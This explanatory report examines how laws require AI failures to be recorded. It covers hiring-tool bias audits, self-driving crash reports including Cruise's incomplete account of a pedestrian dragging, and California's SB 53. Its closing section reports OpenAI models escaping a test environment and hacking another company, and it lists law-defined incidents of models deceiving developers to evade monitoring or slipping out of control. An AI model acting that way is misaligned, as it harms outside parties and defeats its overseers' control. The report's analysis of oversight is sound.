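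In 2025 the employment department wouldn't tell CalMatters whether it was still using the fraud tool, saying that details would help criminals. That is a plausible reason to keep the scoring method secret, but a much weaker reason to hide that the scoring exists. In 2026 the department disclosed the system by name without revealing its rules. Still, having a motive for secrecy doesn't prove that it led to the department's first answer. An investigator would need to see what staff wrote when they filled in the survey.

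New York could pick 20 of the 162 employers and ask what work the dismissed employees did and who or what does it now. Those interviews would be a better check on the count of zero than another 750 notices. A blank box is probably accurate if the employer simply closed a branch, but if a chatbot now handles the calls of a dismissed customer-service team, the employer should have to explain why it left the box blank.

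### Whether assessments prevent harm

Impact assessments are mainly meant to prevent failures, so it may be unfair to judge them by the failures they reveal. A developer who has to write down how a tool could hurt people might notice a problem and fix it, and no incident report would record the injury that was prevented. Colorado's confidentiality rules make more sense given this purpose, because a company may be more honest about a weakness if its competitors and opponents in court can't easily read about it. The 2024 act also gave companies a reason to look for violations by offering a legal defense to those that found and cured them through testing or internal review and followed a recognized risk framework.

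The best evidence for this effect is the review of Doctronic's drug list before launch, which made the list safer but missed flecainide. But those reviewers came from outside the company, and the state could refuse to sign. A deployer in Colorado would have written its own assessment and kept it in its own records.

California's inventory gives weaker support. The Department of Cannabis Control is building a tool that checks whether packaging appeals to children, and it completed a risk assessment that the technology department reviewed. It compared the tool's output with its inspectors' on hundreds of images and planned quarterly checks for drift and invented answers. These are useful precautions, but the inventory doesn't show whether the assessment prompted them or merely recorded them. In spring 2025, one California State University campus began developing a tool for screening job applications.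 The university dropped it that October without giving a reason, so an assessment may have exposed a problem, or the tool may have worked poorly.

The preventive argument hardly applies to older systems. An inventory entry written after COMPAS had been in use for ten years can't have influenced the decision to buy it. The entry could still lead to changes, but the entries for the corrections systems mainly describe training, audits and overrides that were already in place.

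The assessment form could include a list of what the organization changed because of the assessment, with the date of each change and the earlier design. A regulator could then compare error rates before and after the changes, which would help show whether assessments improve systems. If most assessments list no changes, either the systems were already good or the assessments were mostly paperwork, and a few independent tests would show which explanation is right.

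## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor test their hiring software and to publish the results, whereas California's privacy rules let businesses assess their own systems and keep the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. The audits have produced figures about real applicants, but few employers have posted any, and the figures cover only one kind of failure.

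### What an employer has to do

The law covers software built on machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. This could include a tool that scores résumés, but not one that only schedules interviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules narrow the definition to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weighs more heavily than any other criterion, or uses to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

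An employer with such a tool needs an audit no more than a year old. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary on its website, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires this to include the number of applicants in each category. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.)

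The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice explains how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, but the employer doesn't have to grant an alternative unless another law requires it.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that the notice rules contain three obligations, that breaching each can be a separate violation, and that total penalties have no cap. But the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, according to *Null Compliance*. If using an unaudited tool counts as a single violation, ignoring the law for a year costs at most $547,500.

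Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

### Working out the impact ratio

If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, below the customary threshold of 0.80. This ratio is weak evidence about the tool if few people applied, because the gap could be due to chance.

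Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, use the standard test for this. It divides the gap between the two selection rates by the amount of random variation to expect:

z = (0.20 − 0.15) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the overall selection rate (17.5% if the groups are the same size), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women. A z of 1.96 or more is conventionally called "statistically significant", because a tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

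| | 1,000 men and 1,000 women | 100 men and 100 women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 200 men, 150 women | 20 men, 15 women |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| z | 2.94 | 0.93 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large from a tool that treats both alike | 0.3% | 35% |

With 100 applicants per group, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80. The difference between the original selection rates would become statistically significant at about 444 applicants per group.

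DCWP has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves it to the auditor, according to Cooley's *NYC Releases FAQ on City's AEDT Law* (2023). Readers can still calculate significance themselves, because the posted summary should contain the selection rates and applicant counts needed for the calculation.

The 0.80 mark can also make a larger gap look better than a smaller one. A tool that selects 60% of men and 50% of women has a ratio of 0.83, which passes. But for every 1,000 women who apply, it selects 100 fewer than it would at the men's rate, while the tool in the first example selects 50 fewer.

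Many tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor works out what share of each group scored above the median for all applicants, and compares the shares as a ratio. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But the employer would still interview no women if it interviewed only the 20 highest scorers and all of them were men.

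### Looking for the audits

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students searched in the fall of 2023 for the documents the law requires. They covered 391 employers and spent up to 30 minutes on each, much as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices in total, and only 11 employers had published both.

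Of the 391 employers, 124 had no job openings in the city at the time. Among the 267 that did, there were 14 audits and 12 notices. We can't conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, mainly because nobody outside these companies knows how many used a tool that the law covers.

Two banks that lease the same résumé-scoring software may not both need an audit. Suppose the first gives the score 40% of the weight in its hiring decisions, and experience and education 30% each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs every other criterion. If the second gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, and doesn't use the score to overrule them, it can legally skip the audit. Both banks could reject an applicant because of the same low score, but the applicant would find an audit only on the first bank's website.

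An employer with no posted audit might also be waiting for an auditor, have put the report somewhere the students didn't look, or be hiding a bad result. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The law gives applicants no formal way to challenge that answer.

These figures are best treated as a baseline from the law's first months. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to shops or warehouses. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Published audits were still scarce in September 2024. That month, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cited a crowd-sourced tracker with reports from 25 companies, two of which had since taken theirs down.

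### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) summarizes the review's conclusion that the department had not designed or put in place an effective enforcement system.

DCWP had found one problem in its review of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of what the Comptroller called "potential" violations. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. A single company may account for more than one of the 17 instances.

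The result is worse than it looks because the sample included only employers that had made some effort to comply. The 32 names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that identified companies with published audits. The comparison leaves out every employer that posted nothing, and those are the employers one would expect to have the more serious violations.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by making 12 calls to 311, the city's information line. Only three calls reached DCWP, and on one call the operator advised complaining to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Because the sample is small, the true share of calls that operators route correctly could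 be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, but even 57% would be poor for a system that depends on complaints.

Fixing the phone line probably wouldn't produce many more complaints, though. Rejected applicants often get a form letter or no reply. To complain usefully, they would have to suspect that software had scored them, know that the law exists, and notice that an audit or notice was missing. The low number of complaints (two) is therefore very weak evidence that employers were complying.

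Six months earlier, DCWP's then commissioner had told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that. She described its method as an "education-first approach". The lack of expertise and resources is a fair explanation for weak technical reviews, but the department largely failed to use the help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

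The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, clarify how to file them, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to take the steps most likely to show whether non-compliance was widespread: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigating the problems the Comptroller had flagged.

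The department's overall enforcement became more aggressive in 2026. Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January. His first initiatives concerned hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. By November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them.

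No penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026, although the department could have cases under way. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. If the study covers only employees, it will miss the applicants whom the tools screened out.

### What the posted ratios show

The 18 reports in *Null Compliance* included duplicates, because some employers posted the same report as their software vendor. The 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, of which nine (2.3%) were below 0.80.

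This result may be good news about hiring software, or it may mean that employers post favorable audits and withhold unfavorable ones. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.80. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down its report before the students began searching, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas. That employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and the auditors' impressions aren't a count. Still, the 2.3% probably makes the tools that employers use look better than they are.

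Employers have an obvious motive not to post their audit results. A posted ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) describes a case against the software company Workday, brought by a Black job seeker who says its tools helped reject him for more than 100 positions. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal discrimination law, but the companies that use its software still face legal risk.

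Even the posted reports left out about 20% of their impact ratios, because the city lets auditors skip any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups. The exemption is meant to avoid noisy results from tiny samples, but a percentage is the wrong way to do that because it can also exclude large groups. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, auditors could skip a group of 1,900, which is more than enough people to detect a gap like the one in the worked example.

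An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several of the vendor's clients, provided it contributes its own. Pooling helps with small samples. It can also make a biased result disappear, as in this invented case:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 250 of 500 | 300 of 500 | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 250 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 0.60 |
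| Both together | 500 of 1,000 | 450 of 1,000 | 0.90 |

Bommasani and colleagues found something similar in real data. They studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics, a vendor whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games, had screened the applicants between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every racial group they compared passed.

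The researchers then analyzed each position separately. In 10.6% of positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.80 and the gap was statistically significant. About 26% of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 40,800 more applications would have moved forward.

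In a test of hundreds of positions, some will look biased by chance. These figures are corrected for that. Without the correction, the share of positions with a problem for Black applicants would be 17.6%. The data come from a single vendor, cover employers around the world and mostly predate the New York law, so they can't show how many of the posted audits hide the same pattern. But pymetrics was trying to remove bias from each of its models, and a pooled audit would have indicated that it had succeeded. The city's guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled ratios and ratios for each position.

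### What the audits can't show

About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data hadn't stated their race. Suppose a tool selects 45% of the Black applicants who state their race but only 30% of those who don't, and 50% of white applicants either way. The audit would report a ratio of 0.90 because it counts only applicants who stated their race. If 60% of Black applicants had left the question blank, the true ratio would be 0.72. The reported ratio could also be too low, and the audit can't show whether it is too low or too high.

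An employer that doesn't collect demographic data can use test data instead, if its summary explains why it did so and where the data came from. DCWP has set no requirements for the test data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law while building compliance software. Their paper, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also lists the reliability of the data among the law's problems.

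*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules also don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the hiring process around it. A tool might recommend men and women equally, but if recruiters then pick mostly men from its list, an audit of the tool alone would miss the bias. Such an audit could also find bias that recruiters go on to correct.

Impact ratios don't measure accuracy. To test accuracy, an auditor would have to know how the applicants would have performed in the job, but employers learn that only about the people they hire.

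The audits also don't measure whether the same person is rejected by many employers, so each employer's audit could find no problems even if the software rejected the same people everywhere. Pymetrics reuses applicants' game results for 330 days, so they don't replay the games for each job. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, which is more than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

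Defenders of the law can fairly reply that human recruiters publish no impact ratios. A job seeker who reads that a tool scored 0.78 can't tell whether a human recruiter would do better or worse. *Null Compliance* criticizes the law but concludes that it may do the most good by making employers measure their tools and think about whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Whether that reduced discrimination depends on what the employer used instead, and the law doesn't require anyone to check.

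An employer could learn much more by interviewing a random sample of the people its tool rejected, without telling the interviewers who had been rejected. Suppose it interviewed 200 of them and wanted to hire 30, or 15%. The average position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications and, at the software's overall rate, about 1,000 rejections. A similar tool would then be rejecting around 150 suitable people for each position, and the employer could compare that figure by race and sex.

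## Crash reports on self-driving vehicles

Companies testing self-driving cars in California have filed crash reports since 2014, and these are the oldest state-mandated record of failures by AI in use. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026) had received 915 reports by January 9, 2026, and posts those from 2019 onward on its website. Researchers often combine the California reports with the federal crash reports, which cover the whole country. Some companies also publish their mileage, so researchers can calculate crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers.

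### What companies must file

Until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* required companies to report within ten days any collision that damaged property or hurt someone, but only if the car was running under a testing permit. It did not cover robotaxis carrying paying passengers under a deployment permit, even if they used the same software, so the state's record covered a shrinking share of the driving as companies moved from testing to commercial service.

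The rules that took effect on April 28, 2026 close this gap. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies with deployed cars must send the state the full federal report on each reportable crash in California, and a matching rule covers test cars. The state therefore gets the crash description even when the company has asked the federal government to withhold it from the public. The new reporting rules don't require the DMV to publish the reports, though, so outsiders may not see these descriptions.

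| Report to the DMV | Test cars | Deployed cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Within five days or monthly, by severity | Same |
| Miles driven by the software | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Driverless cars stuck in traffic | Monthly | Quarterly |
| System failures that made a human take over | Monthly | Quarterly, for cars that rely on a human as backup |
| Hard braking | Monthly | No regular report |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Same |

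The first monthly data were due on August 26, 2026 and the first quarterly data by September 30, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The mileage reports matter most because calculating crash rates requires miles driven, which companies do not have to report under the federal order.

The federal order covers crashes in which the technology was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It applies both to self-driving cars and to driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. Analysts have to separate the two because a robotaxi crash and a crash by an inattentive driver using assisted steering are different kinds of failure. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so there can be more reports than crashes.

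NHTSA's June 2025 amendment to the order set the damage threshold for minor crashes at $1,000 and extended the deadline for reporting the most severe ones from one day to five. The law firm Sidley concluded in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment significantly eased some of the duties. California's old rule had no damage threshold, but the state adopted the federal one along with the federal report. Since April 2026, its record has therefore excluded the most minor crashes of test cars and included the crashes of deployed cars, so counts from before and after that date aren't comparable.

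NHTSA's crash reporting order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. In 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years. If the federal government rescinds the order, companies must keep reporting to California under the order's June 2025 version. But if NHTSA revises the order, California's rule for deployed cars changes with it. If NHTSA raised the damage threshold to $10,000, California could lose many reports that it would still receive if the order were rescinded.

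### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For years, companies testing in California also reported disengagements, the times when a human took over from the software or the software gave up control. The California DMV (2026) published these figures annually with the test mileage, which exceeded 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The press ranked companies by miles per disengagement, a figure that resembles a safety score.

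The ranking was close to meaningless because companies counted different things. Apple's filing for 2018 is the clearest example. Through June, it recorded 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. In July it began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a broken traffic rule. It then recorded 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles, a roughly 6,000-fold drop that better cars can't explain.

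The comparison would have been unfair even with a single definition. A test driver who takes over at the first sign of trouble is doing the job well but makes the company look worse. A company could also improve its score by testing on quiet suburban streets instead of in central San Francisco.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. The industry had opposed expanding the reports and asked for a narrower measure. Companies now report a takeover only if it was a response to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the software from reliably doing its share of the driving. They must report these failures even if a simulation predicts that no crash would have followed.

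The new definition still leaves companies some discretion. If a test car drifts toward a cyclist without detecting any fault and the driver grabs the wheel, the company might classify this as a system failure or as a precaution. Outsiders would need the vehicle's data to judge.

Hard braking is easier to compare because the rule defines it in physical units. Braking counts as hard when a test car slows at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 meters per second of speed, or about 7 miles per hour. The California DMV also requires the company to report what object the software was responding to when the car braked. The options include "no recognized object", so a company whose cars often brake for nothing would have to record it. But the rule covers only roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, which leaves out most streets in San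 Francisco. Deployed robotaxis don't have to file these reports.

### Crashes per mile

The best evidence on crash rates concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, because it has driven the most miles without a human at the wheel and publishes its mileage. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared its crashes with human benchmarks in a 2024 study covering 7.1 million miles and a 2025 study covering 56.7 million. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the types of crash that driverless cars and humans have, cites both studies. Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, studied insurance claims.

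| Miles | Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes with any reported injury | 0.6 per million miles | 2.8 per million miles | 80% (about 49–95%) |
| 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes | 2.1 per million miles | 4.68 per million miles | 55% (about 26–75%) |
| 25.3 million | Property-damage claims | 9 claims | 78 expected | 88% (about 78–95%) |
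| 25.3 million | Bodily-injury claims | 2 claims | 26 expected | 92% (about 72–99%) |
| 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | – | – | 96% (87–99%) |
| 56.7 million | Crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | – | – | 85% (39–99%) |

The intervals marked "about" are approximate and account only for chance variation in Waymo's small crash counts, not for errors in the human benchmark. The 80% reduction in injury crashes, for example, is based on about four Waymo crashes, compared with 20 expected from the benchmark.

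These differences are large, consistent across three kinds of record, and hard to explain by chance. But the studies required several choices that affect the results, and Waymo's own employees made many of them.

Waymo's record counts each Waymo car that crashes, so the human benchmark must also count cars rather than crashes. If two people each drive 500,000 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in a million miles, but two cars have crashed. Counting crashes instead would make human drivers seem up to twice as safe as they are.

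Minor crashes create a bigger problem, because a self-driving car's sensors can record a light tap in a parking lot and its operator may have to report it, while two human drivers might just drive off. In a 2023 study of crash costs for NHTSA, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that police never record about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes that injure someone. If a robotaxi fleet and a group of human drivers both had ten property-damage crashes per million miles, the fleet's reports would show ten and police records would show four, so the robotaxis would look two and a half times as dangerous.

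Researchers can adjust the human figures upward to allow for crashes missing from police records, but the adjustment is an estimate and makes self-driving cars look better. It changes injury results moderately. If a study finds an 80% reduction after adjusting for the missing 32%, the reduction would still be about 71% without the adjustment. Property damage results depend much more on the adjustment, so comparisons of serious crashes are more trustworthy. To address this uncertainty, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares crash types under broader and narrower assumptions about which crashes would reach police records.

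Insurance claims partly avoid the problem because people who want money for repairs have a reason to file even if they don't call the police. But liability claims reflect who was at fault more than how many crashes happened. If a human driver rear-ends a stopped Waymo, the claim will usually go to that driver's insurer. Claims also take time to arrive and settle, so recent miles can look safer than they were.

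The choice of human drivers matters too, because some drive drunk or in old cars without automatic emergency braking. Di Lillo and colleagues therefore also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars that have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring self-driving cars, reports that the reductions were nearly as large, at 86% for property-damage claims and 90% for bodily-injury claims. Better safety equipment probably doesn't explain most of Waymo's advantage, then.

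Crash types suggest where the advantage comes from. In the study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a human might misjudge a gap or run a red light. Its cars are less able to prevent other drivers from hitting them from behind. For *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots in 970 California autonomous vehicle crash reports*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to extract data from California's forms for 2014 to 2026. The most common pattern, found in 266 of the 970 reports (27.4%), was a rear-end crash involving a stopped self-driving car.

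This share can be higher for self-driving cars than for human drivers even if self-driving cars are hit from behind less often, because it also depends on how many other crashes they have. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and are hit from behind in 20 of them. If a self-driving fleet has 30 crashes over the same distance and is hit from behind in 12, its share is 40%, compared with 20% for human drivers, but it is hit from behind 40% less often.

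Deaths are still too rare for a precise comparison with human drivers. By December 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles with no human driver. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in about two over that distance. The results also apply only to Waymo, on the roads and in the conditions where it chose to operate, so they can't be used to judge a rival with different software.

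### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

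Cruise told the public that another driver had caused the crash and that its own car had braked aggressively. It showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. On October 3 it filed the one-day report that the federal order then required. Senior staff knew about the dragging by then, but neither that report nor the follow-up report ten days after the crash mentioned it.

Cruise staff also met regulators on October 3. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that the staff had meant to play the full video and rely on it to show what had happened. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The DMV maintained that it had seen footage only up to the first stop. It learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, asked Cruise for the rest of the video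 and received it on October 13.

On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. The financial penalties came much later:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 for withholding information |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports |
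| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |

These penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company in which General Motors had invested more than $10 billion. Losing its permits harmed Cruise far more. The company never resumed its driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

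Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude toward regulators, but didn't find that staff had set out to deceive them. Even if staff had no such intent, the case is a serious warning about reports that companies write themselves. Everything Cruise first reported about the initial impact could have been accurate and still have misled readers about what its car had done. The human driver caused the first collision, but Cruise's software was at fault for the dragging, which regulators most needed to know about.

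An outsider who compared where the car first stopped with where first responders freed the woman from beneath it, some 20 feet away, would have known that the car had moved again and could have asked about it. Cruise didn't have to explain the movement on the reporting form, because the company decided what to put in the description.

California's list of crash reports has no Cruise entry for October 2, 2023, the date of the most consequential self-driving crash in the state's history. The California DMV gives no reason. The most likely explanation is that the old rule covered only cars on testing permits, and Cruise also had a deployment permit. A researcher who relied only on this list would have missed the crash.

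The 2026 rules would now require a report, and they let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. But they leave a gap that the Cruise case should have exposed. Cars must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the rules set no minimum for the time afterwards, when the Cruise car dragged the woman. The DMV can ask for later footage if the company has kept it.

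### Who found the problems in 2025 and 2026

Crash reports may miss dangerous maneuvers that don't end in a collision. In the fall of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus that had its stop arm out and lights flashing. NHTSA opened its first investigation after the video appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta reported six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

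Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus violations* (Wilson, 2026). The fault could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. Waymo's filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Neither the federal order nor California's crash rule would have required a report on any of these incidents, because none involved a crash, even though a car that passes a school bus while children are crossing could kill a child.

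On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into school bus safety violations, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March.

Neither statement gives a failure rate. NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents from the public file, and the period after the fix is longer than the few months of school before it. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly number had fallen by more than half. Waymo's figure, by contrast, could understate violations, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.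 The useful measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus. Waymo could probably calculate this from its cars' recordings if its software recognized the buses correctly.

Mandatory reports have worked better for collisions. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their software could let them hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier, initially citing 22 incidents, including 17 collisions. The federal order required companies to report collisions like these, so investigators could look for a pattern without waiting for someone to post a video. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the company contacted NHTSA the same day.

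A low crash count for a recent quarter may only mean that a company hasn't filed all its reports yet. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because many of its crash reports had come in months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection. Some of these crashes involved driver assistance rather than driverless cars, but late reports make recent counts unreliable for both.

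California has added two ways to learn about dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a self-driving car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must pass to the DMV. The DMV can also question a company after a credible report from the public, including one posted online, and ask it to identify every incident of the same type. The second would be more useful for the school-bus problem, because police rarely follow school buses and a single bystander's video can prompt a search of the whole fleet's records.

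### What makes the record usable

Most crashes are visible to someone outside the company, such as the other driver, a passenger or a repair shop, so a company that hides a serious crash risks one of them reporting it. A rejected job applicant or a patient with an unsuitable prescription may never know that anything went wrong, and in that case nobody can contradict the company.

Federal reports also use a fixed form that records the date, vehicle and injury severity in the same way, so researchers can group thousands of crashes without interpreting each company's prose. The definition of a crash leaves less room for argument than the definition of a disengagement did. A damage threshold can determine whether a minor scrape is counted, but companies can't describe a crash that injures a pedestrian as a precaution.

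Dividing these counts by mileage gives crash rates. Waymo published its mileage voluntarily, so the best studies are about Waymo, and outsiders know much less about companies that haven't published theirs. California's new mileage reports could extend the comparison to every company on its roads if the DMV publishes them in enough detail. The companies will still supply the figures, but they will report each vehicle separately, so an auditor could check a sample against odometers or charging records.

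Police and insurance records let researchers compare self-driving cars with human drivers, and they provide a second account of crashes that companies report. They were created for other purposes, and their gaps differ from those in company reports. Police miss minor crashes that sensors record, while an insurer may receive a claim for a crash that the company described as harmless. These records contain much less information about causes. A police report can show that a robotaxi was at an intersection and describe the damage, but explaining why the car moved usually requires the software's logs, which only the company has.

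## What frontier developers must report under California and New York law

Most serious robotaxi crashes have witnesses outside the company, but when an AI model misbehaves inside the company that built it, the only record may be the company's own logs. Outsiders therefore depend much more on what the law requires the company to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first state law of its kind, took effect on January 1, 2026. The law's first big test came that July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked another company. State officials said OpenAI didn't have to report the incident.

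### Four kinds of incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It therefore covers unreleased models. Every such company must report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a penalty for failing to. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

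| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" becomes real | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
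| Deception | The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | None, but the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. The act's definition of catastrophic risk covers only three kinds of model behavior: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; and evading the control of its developer or user.

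These definitions leave out some events that most people would call critical. Suppose a criminal tells a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, and 40 patients die. The death toll is too low to count as a catastrophe. The model did what its user asked, so its developer probably hasn't lost control of it, although the act doesn't define "loss of control". Nobody gained unauthorized access to the weights, and the model didn't deceive its developer. On the most natural reading, the developer doesn't have to report the attack. The developer of the world's most capable model also wouldn't have to report the theft of its weights if nobody was hurt.

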